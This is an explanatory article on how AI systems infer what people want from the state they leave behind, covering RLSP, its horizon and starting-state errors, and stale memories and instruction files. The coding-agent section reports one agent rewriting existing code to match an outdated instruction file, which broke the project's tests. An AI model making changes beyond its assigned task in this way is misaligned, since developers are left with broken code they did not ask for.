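# How the state of the world can mislead an AI system about what people want

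## How a robot infers what people want from the state they left

In preference inference from the state of the world, an AI system learns what people want from surroundings they have already shaped, without watching them act or asking them. People tidy rooms, prune hedges and name variables to suit themselves, so the results are evidence about their preferences. To interpret this evidence, the system needs some account of how the surroundings came to look as they do. If that account is wrong, the system can reach confident but false conclusions about what people want.

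*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with a household robot. Alice asks the robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a fragile vase in the way. If the robot counts only reaching the door, it walks straight through the vase, even though it can predict that the vase will break, because nothing in its instructions tells it to avoid that. But Alice was walking around the room long before the robot arrived, and the vase is still intact. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) explains what the robot can infer from this. If Alice had wanted the vase broken, she would have broken it, and if she hadn't cared either way, she would probably have knocked it over at some point. So she cares about keeping it intact, and the robot should go round it.

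Inferring what people want from the state of the world is useful because people rarely think to mention what is already as they like it. Shah and Krasheninnikov imagine a robot waiter that earns a reward for each dish it serves. The reward gives it a reason to hurry but no reason to keep oil off the furniture or stay clear of the wine bottles. Nobody could write down every such prohibition, but the robot could infer many of them from the clean floor and the upright bottles. Telling the robot to change as little as possible is a cruder remedy, and it also rules out changes that people want. Such a robot might buy coffee rather than make it, to avoid using water and the coffee maker.

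A robot can also use the same reasoning to find things to do. A basket of apples beside an apple tree suggests that someone wants apples picked. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the example of shoes at an entrance that somebody must have taken the trouble to line up. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, measure an AI catastrophe partly by how far an agent undoes the benefits of past human activity. They cite Shah and colleagues for the claim that this activity makes the present state informative about what people value.

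Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) apply a similar idea to household tidying in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*. They had 72 people arrange household objects in places such as pantries, fridges and cabinets, and built 110,000 test cases from the results. Models that used both a person's earlier arrangements and the current half-filled shelves did better than models that used only one of the two. Every object in the dataset is where one person deliberately put it, so the models did not have to handle the hardest part of the problem, which is working out whether a placement was deliberate and whose choice it was.

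### The parts of the model

We need some definitions to turn the argument about the vase into a calculation. A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment, including where Alice and the robot are and whether the vase is whole. The observed state, $s_0$, is the one the robot finds when it first looks. Alice began acting $T$ time steps earlier, in the starting state $s_{-T}$, and $T$ is called the past horizon. The dynamics are the rules by which one state leads to the next, with and without human action. For example, the vase breaks if Alice walks into it, and it does not mend itself afterwards.

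Features are the properties of a state that a preference can count. For this room Shah and colleagues coded the number of broken vases, whether someone is standing on a carpet, and the location of each door. A reward function gives each state a number for how much a person wants it, and here the number is a weighted sum of the features:

$$r(s;\theta) = \theta^{\top} f(s)$$

where $f(s)$ lists the features of state $s$ and $\theta$ lists their weights. "Alice cares about vases" then becomes a claim about one entry in $\theta$: the weight on broken vases is negative.

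Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers $\theta$ from what someone does. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well on it. The usual input to IRL is a set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains that any IRL method needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how behaviour follows from reward. Even with the right model, several reward functions typically fit the same behaviour equally well. The task is harder still in Shah and colleagues' work, because their robot sees only the final state.

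Researchers commonly model people as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often than worse ones, with probability rising exponentially with an action's value. The simplest model, in which people always take the best available action, is too strict to be useful because a single mistake would rule out the true reward.

$$P(a \mid s,\theta) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a;\theta)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a';\theta)\big)}$$

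Here $Q(s,a;\theta)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, including later rewards, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If two actions differ in value by 1, a person with $\beta = 1$ takes the better one 73% of the time, and a person with $\beta = 5$ takes it more than 99% of the time. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, so her behaviour contains no information about what she wants.

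This curve is convenient, but Jeon and colleagues also derive it as the distribution that assumes the least about someone whose average reward is within a fixed margin of the best achievable. A wider margin means a lower $\beta$. Shah and colleagues in effect set $\beta$ to 1 and let the size of the reward weights play its role, so a large penalty on broken vases means both that Alice cares about the vases and that she rarely breaks one by mistake.

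### From one state to a reward

With a recording of Alice, the robot could multiply together the probabilities of everything she did. It has no recording, so it adds up over everything she might have done. The likelihood of the observed state is a sum over all pasts that end in it:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} P(a_t \mid s_t,\theta)\; \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

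Each term is the probability of one complete past, in which Alice began in $s_{-T}$, chose the action $a_t$ at each step, and reached the next state through the dynamics $\mathcal{T}$. Only the probabilities of her actions depend on what she wants. If $\theta$ makes her indifferent to vases, many of her likely walks go through the vase and leave shards on the floor, so the state the robot actually sees is less probable. Whether she likes carpets barely changes the sum, because the room would look much the same either way.

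Writing out every term is practical only for very short pasts. With five possible moves and 20 time steps, there are about 95 trillion action sequences. Shah and colleagues avoid listing them by using dynamic programming. For each time step, the computer stores only the probability of being in each state, then uses those probabilities to calculate the next step's. This works in a gridworld, a simulated room divided into squares, because it has few enough states to enumerate.

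Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), then searches for the weights that give $s_0$ the highest likelihood.

1. Propose a set of weights, and compute how a Boltzmann-rational Alice with those weights would act in every state.
2. Take the pasts that end in $s_0$ and weigh each by how probable it is, given $s_0$ and the proposed weights.
3. Compare the features that occur in those pasts with the features that Alice would be expected to run up under the proposed weights. Raise the weight of any feature that the consistent pasts contain more of, and lower the weight of any they contain less of.
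4. Repeat with the new weights until the two sides match.

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021), which extended the method to simulated robot bodies under the name Deep RLSP, gives an example of this adjustment. Suppose the method's current guess is that the user wants the vase broken. When it simulates backwards from the observed state, the vase is whole in every past. But when it simulates forwards from the start of those pasts, the user breaks the vase. Because of this mismatch, the method lowers the reward for a broken vase and raises the reward for a whole one.

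When actions can have random results, step 3 also needs a correction for luck. Alice chose her action without knowing which result would follow, so the robot shouldn't infer that she wanted a result just because it occurred. Shah and colleagues include this correction in their exact formula.

### Twenty passes

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the evidence from an intact vase can be. Suppose Alice has crossed the room 20 times, and her chance of breaking the vase on each pass is 10% if she is indifferent to it and 1% if she is careful. The vase then survives all 20 passes with probability $0.9^{20} \approx 0.122$ if she is indifferent and $0.99^{20} \approx 0.818$ if she is careful. An intact vase is therefore about 6.7 times as probable if she is careful (the likelihood ratio), so a robot that began with even odds ends up 87% sure that she is.

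The robot's conclusion depends on its prior. If it began by assuming that only one person in ten is careful, it would end up with a 43% probability that Alice is careful. An Alice who wanted the vase gone, and had a 50% chance of acting on that each time she passed, would leave it standing after 20 passes only about once in a million times, so the robot can effectively rule out that hypothesis under any reasonable prior.

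Each pass multiplies the odds by only 1.1, so the robot can draw a strong conclusion only if there were many times when Alice could have broken the vase but didn't. If there were none, it can't draw a conclusion at all. Shah and colleagues built a version of the room in which the vase stands far from any route Alice would sensibly take from her known starting point. The algorithm gave broken vases a weight near zero, so the robot, whose own route passed the vase, broke it.

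RLSP adjusts the size of a penalty rather than choosing between two Alices. In the same example, let $w$ be the penalty Alice attaches to hitting the vase. Suppose each pass is a separate Boltzmann-rational choice between two routes, and that with $w = 0$ she takes the route through the vase 10% of the time because the other is easier to walk. Her chance of hitting it on any pass is then $1/(1 + 9e^{w})$, and the careful Alice's 1% corresponds to a penalty of about 2.4. If the algorithm starts at $w = 0$, the expected number of hits is $20 \times 0.1 = 2$. The pasts consistent with an intact vase contain none, so the algorithm raises the penalty. At $w = 2.4$ the expected number is 0.2, which is still above zero, so it raises the penalty again. With nothing else to limit it, the penalty would rise forever, because a higher penalty always makes an intact vase slightly more likely.

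A prior on the weights stops the climb. Shah and colleagues use a Gaussian prior, which pulls every weight towards zero. In this example, the penalty settles near 0.9 with a standard deviation of 1 and near 2.2 with a standard deviation of 3. So the intact vase shows that Alice minds breakage, but the estimate of how much she minds depends heavily on what the designer assumed beforehand. Shah and colleagues also tried a slower variant that samples many plausible sets of weights instead of returning the best one, which would preserve this uncertainty. It was noisier than RLSP in their early runs, and they didn't pursue it further.

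In the actual vase room, RLSP gave broken vases a negative weight, and once the researchers had added the inferred reward to Alice's instruction, the robot went around the vase. This is weaker support for RLSP than it seems, because two rival methods that infer nothing about Alice, and only penalise change or the loss of reachable states, also kept the vase whole. The apple test separates the methods better. There the robot had no instruction, and the basket had been empty at the start but held two apples in the observed state. Only the robot with RLSP went on to harvest apples. The researchers ran these tests in small gridworlds that they designed to show the method's properties.

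### Why dynamics and features have to come first

A single state by itself is far too little to learn a person's wishes from. In the gridworlds, most of the information came from the exact dynamics and the short list of relevant features that the researchers gave the robot.

A robot that knows the dynamics of its environment can separate what Alice brought about from what would have happened anyway. Shah and Krasheninnikov explain this in terms of effort. Keeping a vase intact in a busy room takes effort, so few reward functions lead to it, and the robot learns something from seeing the vase intact. It learns nothing from dust on the vase, which takes no effort and appears under nearly every reward function. In one of the gridworlds, a toy train runs round a track by itself. RLSP put no weight on the train's position because that position did not help to explain Alice's behaviour. The method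 that penalised every departure from the observed state could not discount the train's motion, so the robot promptly broke the train to keep it in place.

This dependence is a weakness. Skalse and Abate prove that mild errors in the assumed dynamics can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward, even when the observer sees the person's entire pattern of behaviour. A robot that sees only one snapshot has much less information, so there is little reason to expect it to do better.

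The list of features matters for a different reason. Suppose the designer leaves it out and lets the reward function be any rule at all that assigns numbers to states. Many rules will explain $s_0$, and one explains it better than any sensible preference could. Lindner and colleagues write it as

$$R(s) = \mathbf{1}[s = s_0]$$

which gives 1 to exactly the observed state and 0 to everything else. Scale it up enough and an Alice with this reward would steer for $s_0$ and stay there, so the likelihood approaches the highest value that the dynamics allow. It is also useless. The room with one chair moved by a centimetre scores 0, the same as the room on fire. Nor does the rule have anything to offer in the next room, where there is another vase and no state equal to $s_0$. A weight on "number of broken vases" does carry over, because someone decided in advance that broken vases were the kind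 of thing worth counting. Lindner and colleagues therefore have their system learn its features separately, from other data, and use the observed state only to set the weights.

Even with good features, the state of the world can be ambiguous about what people want. In another gridworld, Alice has put one of two batteries into the toy train to keep it running. RLSP inferred that she wants the train to run and also that she dislikes batteries, since either preference would lead to nearly the same state. In the vase room, when RLSP was given Alice's starting point, it assigned carpets a small positive weight because the paths to her door mostly cross carpet. Neither error caused harm in its gridworld, but a robot that applied the dislike of batteries to a kitchen drawer might cause some.

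### What the example took for granted

The 87% in the worked example rests on five assumptions, and some errors in them can do more harm than others. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studied robots that are wrong about which options a person was choosing from. It found that some kinds of error neither help nor harm on average, while others change the inferred reward and the robot's performance. In the vase example, though, each assumption can fail in a way that matters.

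- The robot knew the past: if Alice moved in yesterday and has crossed the room twice, the true likelihood ratio is 1.2 and the vase is evidence of almost nothing.
- It knew the dynamics: if the vase is made of tough plastic, a careless Alice leaves it intact as surely as a careful one.
- Only one person had acted there: if a flatmate quietly replaces every vase that Alice breaks, the robot credits her with a concern that is his.
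- Alice chose roughly rationally: if she is clumsy and hates breaking things, the robot will read a broken vase as a sign that she does not mind.
- Nobody meant to mislead: if a visitor set out a new vase just before the robot arrived, so that it would think Alice careful, the robot still arrives at 87%.

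## Getting the length and start of the past wrong

A robot that finds an intact vase has to assume how many chances Alice has had to break it. In RLSP, that assumption is the past horizon $T$, which the designer sets before the robot sees the room. The designer usually can't know the right value, since Alice may have moved in last week or ten years ago. The vase may also have arrived long after she did, so even the best single $T$ for a whole room is a simplification. An error in $T$ can make the robot too sure or not sure enough about what Alice wants, depending on what it is looking at.

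### How the assumed length changes the answer

In the worked example with the vase, an indifferent Alice broke it on 10% of passes and a careful Alice on 1%. If each time step is one pass, every pass that the vase survives multiplies the odds that Alice is careful by 1.1. A robot that sees the intact vase and assumes 2 passes arrives at odds of 1.2 to 1, while a robot that sees the same vase and assumes 50 passes arrives at 117 to 1.

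Apples in a basket work the other way. Suppose the basket started empty and now holds two apples. At each step Alice picks an apple with probability 20% if she wants apples, and 2% if she is indifferent and only picks one in passing. If $p$ is her picking rate, the chance that she picks exactly two apples in $T$ steps is

$$P(2 \mid p, T) = \binom{T}{2}\, p^2 (1-p)^{T-2}$$

Dividing the value for $p = 0.2$ by the value for $p = 0.02$ gives the odds that she wants apples, for a robot that began with even odds:

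$$100 \times \left(\frac{0.8}{0.98}\right)^{T-2}$$

The 100 comes from the two apples she picked, because each pick is ten times as likely if she wants apples. The second factor comes from the steps on which she picked nothing, each of which is slight evidence against her wanting any.

| Assumed steps | Intact vase: careful against indifferent | Two apples: wants apples against indifferent |
|---|---|---|
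| 2 | 1.2 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 10 | 2.6 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 25 | 11 to 1 | about even |
| 50 | 117 to 1 | 1 to 170 |
| 100 | 14,000 to 1 | 1 to 4.3 million |

The vase is evidence that Alice refrained from doing something, and a longer past means she refrained for longer. The two apples are evidence of work she did, but the picking rate that best fits the basket is $2/T$, so a longer past makes them look like less work. A designer therefore can't avoid error by deliberately guessing high or low. A robot that overestimates $T$ will be too sure of Alice's prohibitions and too quick to dismiss her projects, and a robot that underestimates it will make the opposite mistakes.

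It helps to spread the robot's belief over several values of $T$ instead of choosing one. If the robot thinks 2 passes and 50 passes equally likely before it looks at the vase, the odds that Alice is careful are 1.9 to 1, much closer to the cautious answer than to the confident one. An indifferent Alice would hardly ever leave the vase intact after 50 passes, so if she is indifferent, she probably hasn't been there long. For the apples, with 10 and 100 steps equally likely, the odds are about even. From the basket alone, the robot can't tell whether Alice wants apples and started recently or doesn't much want them and has had plenty of time.

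### The horizon experiment

Shah and colleagues tested how much a wrong $T$ affects RLSP. They ran it with a range of assumed values, let the robot act on each inferred reward for a fixed number of steps, and measured the true reward it collected as a fraction of what an optimal robot would have collected.

They also withheld Alice's starting state and had RLSP treat every state as an equally likely start, because when RLSP knew the starting state and had the wrong $T$, it often found that no past of that length could connect the start to the observed state. Such a mismatch can be used to check $T$. For instance, a toy train that moves round its track at a fixed speed works as a clock. If the robot knows where the train began and where it is now, it can rule out many values of $T$.

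Performance fell when the assumed $T$ was too short. If Alice has taken only one or two actions, they could have served many goals, so the robot remains unsure which one she had.

When the assumed $T$ was too long, the robot still behaved well in the room with the vase, since a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence that Alice looks after it. The robot did worse in the apple world because someone who has collected two apples in 100 steps can't have wanted them much (see the table above).

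In the battery world, the robot's performance dropped for a stranger reason. The toy train stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery. The robot finds the train running and one of the two batteries gone, and the set-up implies that Alice put the battery in two steps earlier. If she has been there for 100 steps, she must have waited until the 98th to do it, although the train had stopped and a battery was within reach. No reward function explains that behaviour well, so RLSP could not infer a sensible one.

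Shah and colleagues conclude that $T$ is an important parameter, but that performance "degrades gracefully" when $T$ is wrong. They write that, at worst, the robot does about as well as it would by following its instructions alone, so RLSP "does not hurt".

The experiment is too narrow to support that conclusion. Overestimating $T$ makes the robot exaggerate how much Alice minds broken vases. She did mind them, so the exaggeration pushed the robot towards the right answer. The experiment had no version in which Alice was indifferent, so it couldn't show whether a long $T$ would make the robot confident of something false.

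The invented numbers could illustrate such a version. Suppose Alice moved in yesterday, has crossed the room twice, and doesn't care about the vase, which the last tenant left behind. The vase has an 81% chance of surviving both passes. If it does, a robot that assumes 50 passes will be 99% sure that she is careful, when the evidence justifies only 55%. An indifferent Alice would get a vase through 50 real passes only about once in 194 tries, so evidence this misleading is rare when the robot's model is correct, but it turns up about four times in five when $T$ is wrong in this way.

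The mistake may only make the robot walk slightly further to get round the vase. But if Alice asks it to clear the room as fast as it can, it will spend time wrapping and storing a vase she would happily throw away. It would treat the last tenant's curtains and half-dead pot plants the same way.

Later researchers have been more cautious about $T$. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, call RLSP "highly sensitive" to it, and Lindner and colleagues, who include Shah, write that a wrong value could cause bad results. Neither group repeated the horizon experiment. Shah and colleagues also warn that the robustness they found may be specific to their gridworlds.

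### Where Alice started

The robot also needs some idea of what the room was like before Alice touched it. If the basket began empty, Alice put both apples in it, but if they were already there, she did no work to collect them. Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with full knowledge of the starting state against RLSP with a uniform prior, which treats every state as an equally likely start.

In most of the test worlds, the uniform prior weakened the inference, but the robot still picked apples, avoided vases and delivered the battery. RLSP put a smaller positive weight on apples in baskets, because the possible starts now included ones with one or two apples already picked. Starts with three or more could not have led to a basket of two, so RLSP ruled them out. It put a smaller penalty on broken vases, because Alice would never have gone near the vase from many of the possible starts. It even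 gave a small positive weight to the train losing charge, since some of the possible pasts began with a train that was almost out of charge and that Alice had let stop.

Knowing less about the starting state also corrected RLSP's mistaken inference that Alice likes carpets. With a uniform prior, RLSP considered many more routes, which often missed the carpets, so the carpet weight fell to nearly zero.

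In the room with the far-away vase, the robot broke the vase when RLSP was given Alice's starting point, but went around it when RLSP used a uniform prior over where she started. That prior included starts at the purple door, from which Alice's shortest route to the black door runs through the vase. Since the vase was intact, RLSP inferred that she had avoided it. Shah and colleagues interpret this as a case where considering a wider range of possible pasts keeps the algorithm from overfitting to a few.

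This success is strange because the evidence came from journeys Alice never made. An indifferent Alice who set out from the same place would have left the same room, and the robot would have inferred the same concern for vases. Lindner and colleagues, who reuse this room to test their own method, say that an algorithm should not learn anything significant about vases there. On that view, RLSP was right to give vases a weight near zero when it knew the start, because there was no evidence either way. The robot then misused that weight by acting as though Alice had no objection.

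### Simulating backwards

Deep RLSP, the version for simulated robot bodies, reduces the importance of both $T$ and the starting state. Instead of summing over every past of length $T$, it samples a few hundred likely ones, and it samples them in reverse. It uses two learned models:

1. An inverse policy takes the current state and guesses which action led to it.
2. An inverse dynamics model takes that action and the current state, and guesses the state before.

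Alternating between the two, the algorithm steps back from $s_0$ as far as the designer likes. It then simulates forwards again and adjusts the reward until the two sets of runs match, as in the earlier example of the user who seemed to want the vase broken. (It also leaves out RLSP's correction for chance.)

In RLSP, $T$ is the time between a start the robot has beliefs about and the state it sees, $s_0$, so a wrong value puts the wrong amount of time between them. Deep RLSP ties its simulated pasts only to $s_0$. It trains its inverse models on a mixture of simulated behaviour rather than on runs that begin where the person really began, so $T$ no longer measures the time since any particular start. Deep RLSP instead uses $T$ as a training schedule, starting with pasts one step long and adding a step whenever the two sets of runs nearly agree, or after ten updates if they don't.

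This discards whatever the designer knew about the start. In Lindner and colleagues' example, Alice is walking out of San Francisco airport. A model given Tokyo as her starting point should simulate a different flight from one given New York, but Deep RLSP's inverse models can't make that distinction. In principle, the algorithm could also infer a past in which the start was identical to $s_0$ and the person stood still, though Lindner and colleagues didn't see this in their experiments. They tried to recover some of the lost information by giving more weight to simulated pasts that began in states similar to the known start, but this made little difference overall.

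In the main experiments, $T$, the number of steps simulated backward, never went above 10. Each backward step relies on a guess about the previous state, and the next step builds on that guess, so errors accumulate. The simulated pasts looked reasonable up to about 10 steps and got much worse between 10 and 30. Runs with $T = 30$ gave poorer results.

Ten steps may be enough to work out how a body got into a pose, but much of the evidence about household preferences is more than ten steps old. In the vase example, ten passes give odds of only 2.6 to 1. In a plain-language account of the method, Lindner and colleagues describe someone who walks into a room, sees a house of cards, and immediately becomes careful because it must have taken so much effort to build. A past of only ten movements would cover the placing of the last card or two. Deep RLSP is less sensitive to the value of $T$, but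 it still needs a long past to cover most of what people have done to a room.

### Does simulating the past help?

Lindner and colleagues checked this by comparing Deep RLSP with AverageFeatures, a simpler method that uses the same learned features but ignores the past. AverageFeatures rewards the robot for being in states whose features resemble those of the observed state. It averages the features when there are several observed states, but the scores below come from a single state. Each score is a mean over three training runs, with its standard error in brackets. The last column gives the score of the policy that supplied the observed state after training on the true reward.

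| Task | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 303 (299) | 6 (2) | 1,000 |
| Cheetah runs forwards | 4,591 (2,073) | 6,466 (3,343) | 13,236 |
| Cheetah runs backwards | 5,730 (2,733) | 12,443 (645) | 13,361 |
| Hopper, run ends at a fall | 68 (8) | 99 (45) | 3,274 |
| Hopper, falls cost points | 1,850 (634) | 2,537 (363) | 3,363 |

The method that ignores the past has the higher average on four of the five tasks, by a large margin on the backward-running cheetah. Deep RLSP has a clearly higher average on the pendulum, but its mean of 303 has a standard error of 299 over three runs, which almost certainly means that one run did well and the other two failed.

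These tasks favor a method that only copies the present, because a state in the simulator includes the speed of every joint as well as its position. One frame of a running cheetah shows a body moving fast in a particular direction, so a robot that keeps its own state close to that frame will run. A photograph of a living room contains no comparable information about movement.

The past did matter in the gridworlds, which are closer to the household problem. Deep RLSP, using the hand-written features, matched the original algorithm in every world, while AverageFeatures failed in several. In the battery world, AverageFeatures inferred from a battery in $s_0$ that batteries should stay where they are, when the useful fact was that Alice had used one to keep the train running. In the apple world, it rewarded the robot partly for staying near where it started, so the robot neglected the furthest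 tree. The robot also broke the vase under AverageFeatures, but only because the feature was coded to count broken vases. $s_0$ had none, so the feature got a weight of zero. Lindner and colleagues expect that AverageFeatures would have passed if they had counted unbroken vases instead.

They also tried to copy two more unusual skills, a cheetah balancing on its front leg and a cheetah making big leaps. Deep RLSP learned a rough version of the balancing from one state, and AverageFeatures produced nothing like it. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers judged the results by watching videos after an automatic measure of similarity proved inconclusive. Copying the leaps closely took 50 observed states. The balancing cheetah sometimes dropped to its feet or fell on its back, which Lindner and colleagues suspect happened because Deep RLSP looked back so few steps.

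### Plans that are not finished

Even a robot with the correct start and the correct $T$ can misjudge where Alice was heading, because RLSP assumes that her plan ended when the robot arrived. To calculate how much she would have valued an action, RLSP adds up only the reward from that action until $s_0$.

Suppose the robot arrives the day before Alice moves house and finds ten packed boxes in the living room. Packing each box took her 1 unit of effort, and being ready when the van comes is worth 50 to her, so the boxes were clearly worth packing. But RLSP's sum stops a day before the move and leaves out the 50. The simplest explanation for all that effort is then that she likes having boxes in her living room. The robot might pack a few more, or try to stop the movers from carrying them out.

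Assuming the wrong end point also makes the robot favour keeping things as they are too strongly. Shah and colleagues note that RLSP is very likely to give $s_0$ the highest reward of any state, since it assumes that $s_0$ is where Alice's efforts led. A robot that has only the inferred reward will then often do nothing. They suggest separating the task Alice was doing from the conditions she kept to while doing it, such as not breaking vases, so that the robot adopts only the conditions. To tell the two apart, they propose modelling Alice as pursuing several subgoals, or the room as the work of several people with different goals. The tasks would then vary while the conditions stayed the same. They left this to future work. They also think RLSP might infer bad rewards if its data covered only part of a long plan, especially with little information about where the plan began, but they don't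 know whether this will be a problem.

Chandra and colleagues drop the assumption that the plan is over. They model someone who starts somewhere, heads for one goal, and gets caught in a snapshot at some point along the way. The observer knows neither the start nor how long the person has been travelling. For a snapshot $x$ and a possible goal $g$, the likelihood is

$$p(x \mid g) = \sum_{\text{paths to } g \text{ through } x} \frac{p(\text{path} \mid g)}{\text{length of path}}$$

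Here $p(\text{path} \mid g)$ is the probability that the person starts where the path starts and then follows it, assuming that they usually take steps that bring them closer to the goal. The formula divides by length because the snapshot could have come at any moment, and a random snapshot of a long journey has only a small chance of catching any particular state. The sum covers paths of every length, so nobody has to choose a $T$.

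This is hard to compute. An earlier method simulated whole journeys and threw away those that missed the observed state. In a grid of 49 squares with only two possible starts, it needed over 300,000 simulated journeys for each goal. Chandra and colleagues start from the snapshot and extend each path in both directions, so that every path passes through it. Going backwards, they favour previous states from which the observed one would have been a likely next step, and at each step they stop with some probability. They then reweight the samples so that these shortcuts don't bias the estimate. The technique comes from computer graphics, where programs trace light from the camera back to the lamps. They report that 10 samples per goal give inferences comparable in quality to the earlier method's.

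One of their tests is close to the problem of the moving boxes. Someone is stacking letter blocks to spell a word when a fire alarm sends them out of the room. The observer has to infer from the blocks on the table which word the person had in mind and which blocks they had touched. In another test, a figure stands beside a green key in a grid with locked doors, and the algorithm infers that the figure wants the key in order to reach a blue gem. RLSP cannot represent a reward that comes after the snapshot, so it would have to explain the approach to the key by something the figure had already gained.

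Chandra and colleagues recruited 200 people for each of their main experiments, and the algorithm's answers correlated strongly with the participants' answers. This shows that the algorithm guesses much as people do, which is what the researchers wanted to model, but people can also guess wrong about an abandoned pile of blocks. The algorithm's 10-sample answer was also further from its 1,000-sample answer for the blocks than for the simple grid. On a scale where 0 means the same distribution and 1 means no overlap, the distance was 0.36 for the blocks and 0.05 for the grid when the figure could have started anywhere. The earlier method scored 0.99 on the blocks because it mostly failed to produce an answer.

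The approach also needs a list of possible goals and assumes that the person has exactly one. It can infer that Alice is packing to move, if moving is on the list, but it has no weight for how much she minds a broken vase along the way. People may well buy a robot because they are about to move, which would make half-finished plans more common than the formula implies, since it assumes that the robot arrives at a random moment.

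### Preferences that have changed

RLSP uses one set of weights for the whole past, and the robot then applies them to the future. But people change their minds, and their surroundings can take years to reflect the change.

Suppose Alice treasured the vase for 40 passes because she thought it had belonged to her grandmother. Then she found out that it came from a supermarket, and she hasn't cared about it for the last 10 passes. The robot knows that there have been 50 passes. If it compares only an Alice who has always been careful with one who never was, the intact vase favours the careful Alice by 117 to 1. But if it also considers an Alice who stopped caring 10 passes ago, the always-careful Alice is only 2.6 times as likely as that one to leave the vase intact. The intact vase is therefore strong evidence that Alice cared at some point, but weak evidence that she still does. Only the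 passes since she changed her mind bear on whether she still cares, and the robot doesn't know how many there were.

A mown lawn is better evidence of current preferences than an intact vase, because grass grows back within weeks if nobody mows it. A vase needs no upkeep, so it can stay intact for decades after people stop caring about it.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests a related problem in language-model assistants that keep notes about their users. In each of its 400 scenarios, the assistant learns a fact about a user, and the user later says something that undermines that fact without mentioning it. In one, a user who cycles to work every day reports months later that they have broken a leg. The researchers asked each system whether the old fact still held, asked it a question that took the old fact for granted, and gave it an ordinary request, such as planning the week's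 commute, that it could answer well only by using the new fact.

The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro from February 2026, got 55.2% right overall. When the old and new statements concerned the same fact, such as where the user lives, it recognised 92% of the changes when asked directly. It used the new fact in 71% of the ordinary requests, and it challenged the outdated assumption in only 30% of the questions that contained one. When the change was indirect, as with the broken leg, the three figures were 69%, 55% and 14%. So the model often recognised that something had changed but still answered using the old information. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) also describes outdated memories affecting an agent's answers even though the agent has recognised the newer ones.

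Much of the trouble in the systems with a separate memory came from leaving old and new notes side by side. When a conflicting statement came in, one of these systems, LightMem, had the old note among its top three results in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those old notes for updating. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that decides, whenever it stores something new, which older notes still hold. With the same underlying model, the overall score rose from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly from recognising changes and rejecting false assumptions. On the ordinary requests, the prototype still scored only 32% and 43%.

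### Old files in a code base

A code base resembles a room more than a set of notes does, because people have worked in it and left it in a certain state. It often includes an instruction file, where developers describe their conventions for coding agents, the AI systems that write and edit software. Developers often leave this file unchanged as the code changes. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which developers had never modified 73.8% of such files after adding them.

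Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the file specified one convention and all the existing code followed another. For example, the file might specify the print command for progress messages while every module used a logging library. They had two agents add a feature to each project. The new code followed the outdated file in 90.1% of the choices. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs. It mostly followed the file anyway, but did so less than half the time when the convention concerned money or configuration. Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, rewrote the existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those.

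Claude Code could see that the file and the code disagreed, so the agents' mistake had little to do with reconstructing the past. Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to the model receiving the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output lower priority so that they don't follow instructions in stray text. Adding one sentence to the user's own instructions, saying that existing code takes precedence over documentation, raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4% and stopped the rewriting.

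That sentence works because the file was the outdated source in all 40 projects. But teams also write down a new convention before they convert the code, and then the file describes what they want now and the code is out of date. An agent with the same sentence in its instructions would keep writing the old style, because it would follow the code without knowing which source is older.

Some outdated instructions do little damage because the code base exposes them. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) explains that if the file names a command or folder that no longer exists, the agent hits an error, recovers, and still delivers a correct fix. An outdated convention about whether to print or log messages causes no error, because the code runs either way.

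*Codified Context* (2026), a report from a large software project, describes at least two occasions when outdated documents led agents to write code that conflicted with recent restructuring. The project partly fixed this with a script that runs at the start of each session. It checks recent changes to the code and warns the agent when part of the program has changed but its description hasn't.

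## Decay, accidents and effects nobody chose

Rooms change even when nobody touches them. Dust settles, metal rusts, and a cup near the edge of a shelf eventually falls. A robot that doesn't account for these changes will misjudge what Alice wants, even if it knows exactly how long she has lived there.

### The dusty vase

Suppose a robot doesn't know that dust settles and assumes a vase gets dusty only if someone puts dust on it. It finds Alice's vase covered in dust and infers that she went to some trouble to make it that way.

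The table illustrates this mistake with invented numbers. It shows the probability of finding the vase dusty for each of three possible Alices, and what the robot concludes if it starts by considering all three equally likely.

| Alice | Dusty, if dust never settles | Conclusion | Dusty, if dust settles | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes dust | 0.9 | 99% | 0.99 | 44% |
| Is indifferent | 0.01 | 1% | 0.95 | 42% |
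| Likes it clean | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.30 | 13% |

The 0.30 allows for a robot that arrives between cleanings, or in a month when Alice was too busy to dust.

With a correct model of how dust settles, the robot can hardly tell an Alice who likes dust from one who doesn't care, since both would leave the vase alone. But the dust still lowers the probability that she likes the vase clean from 33% to 13%, because she could have wiped it off. So changes that happen by themselves can still be evidence of what people want. For example, a ripe cheese in a cellar is good evidence that its owner wants ripe cheese, even though bacteria ripened it, because the owner could have eaten it months ago.

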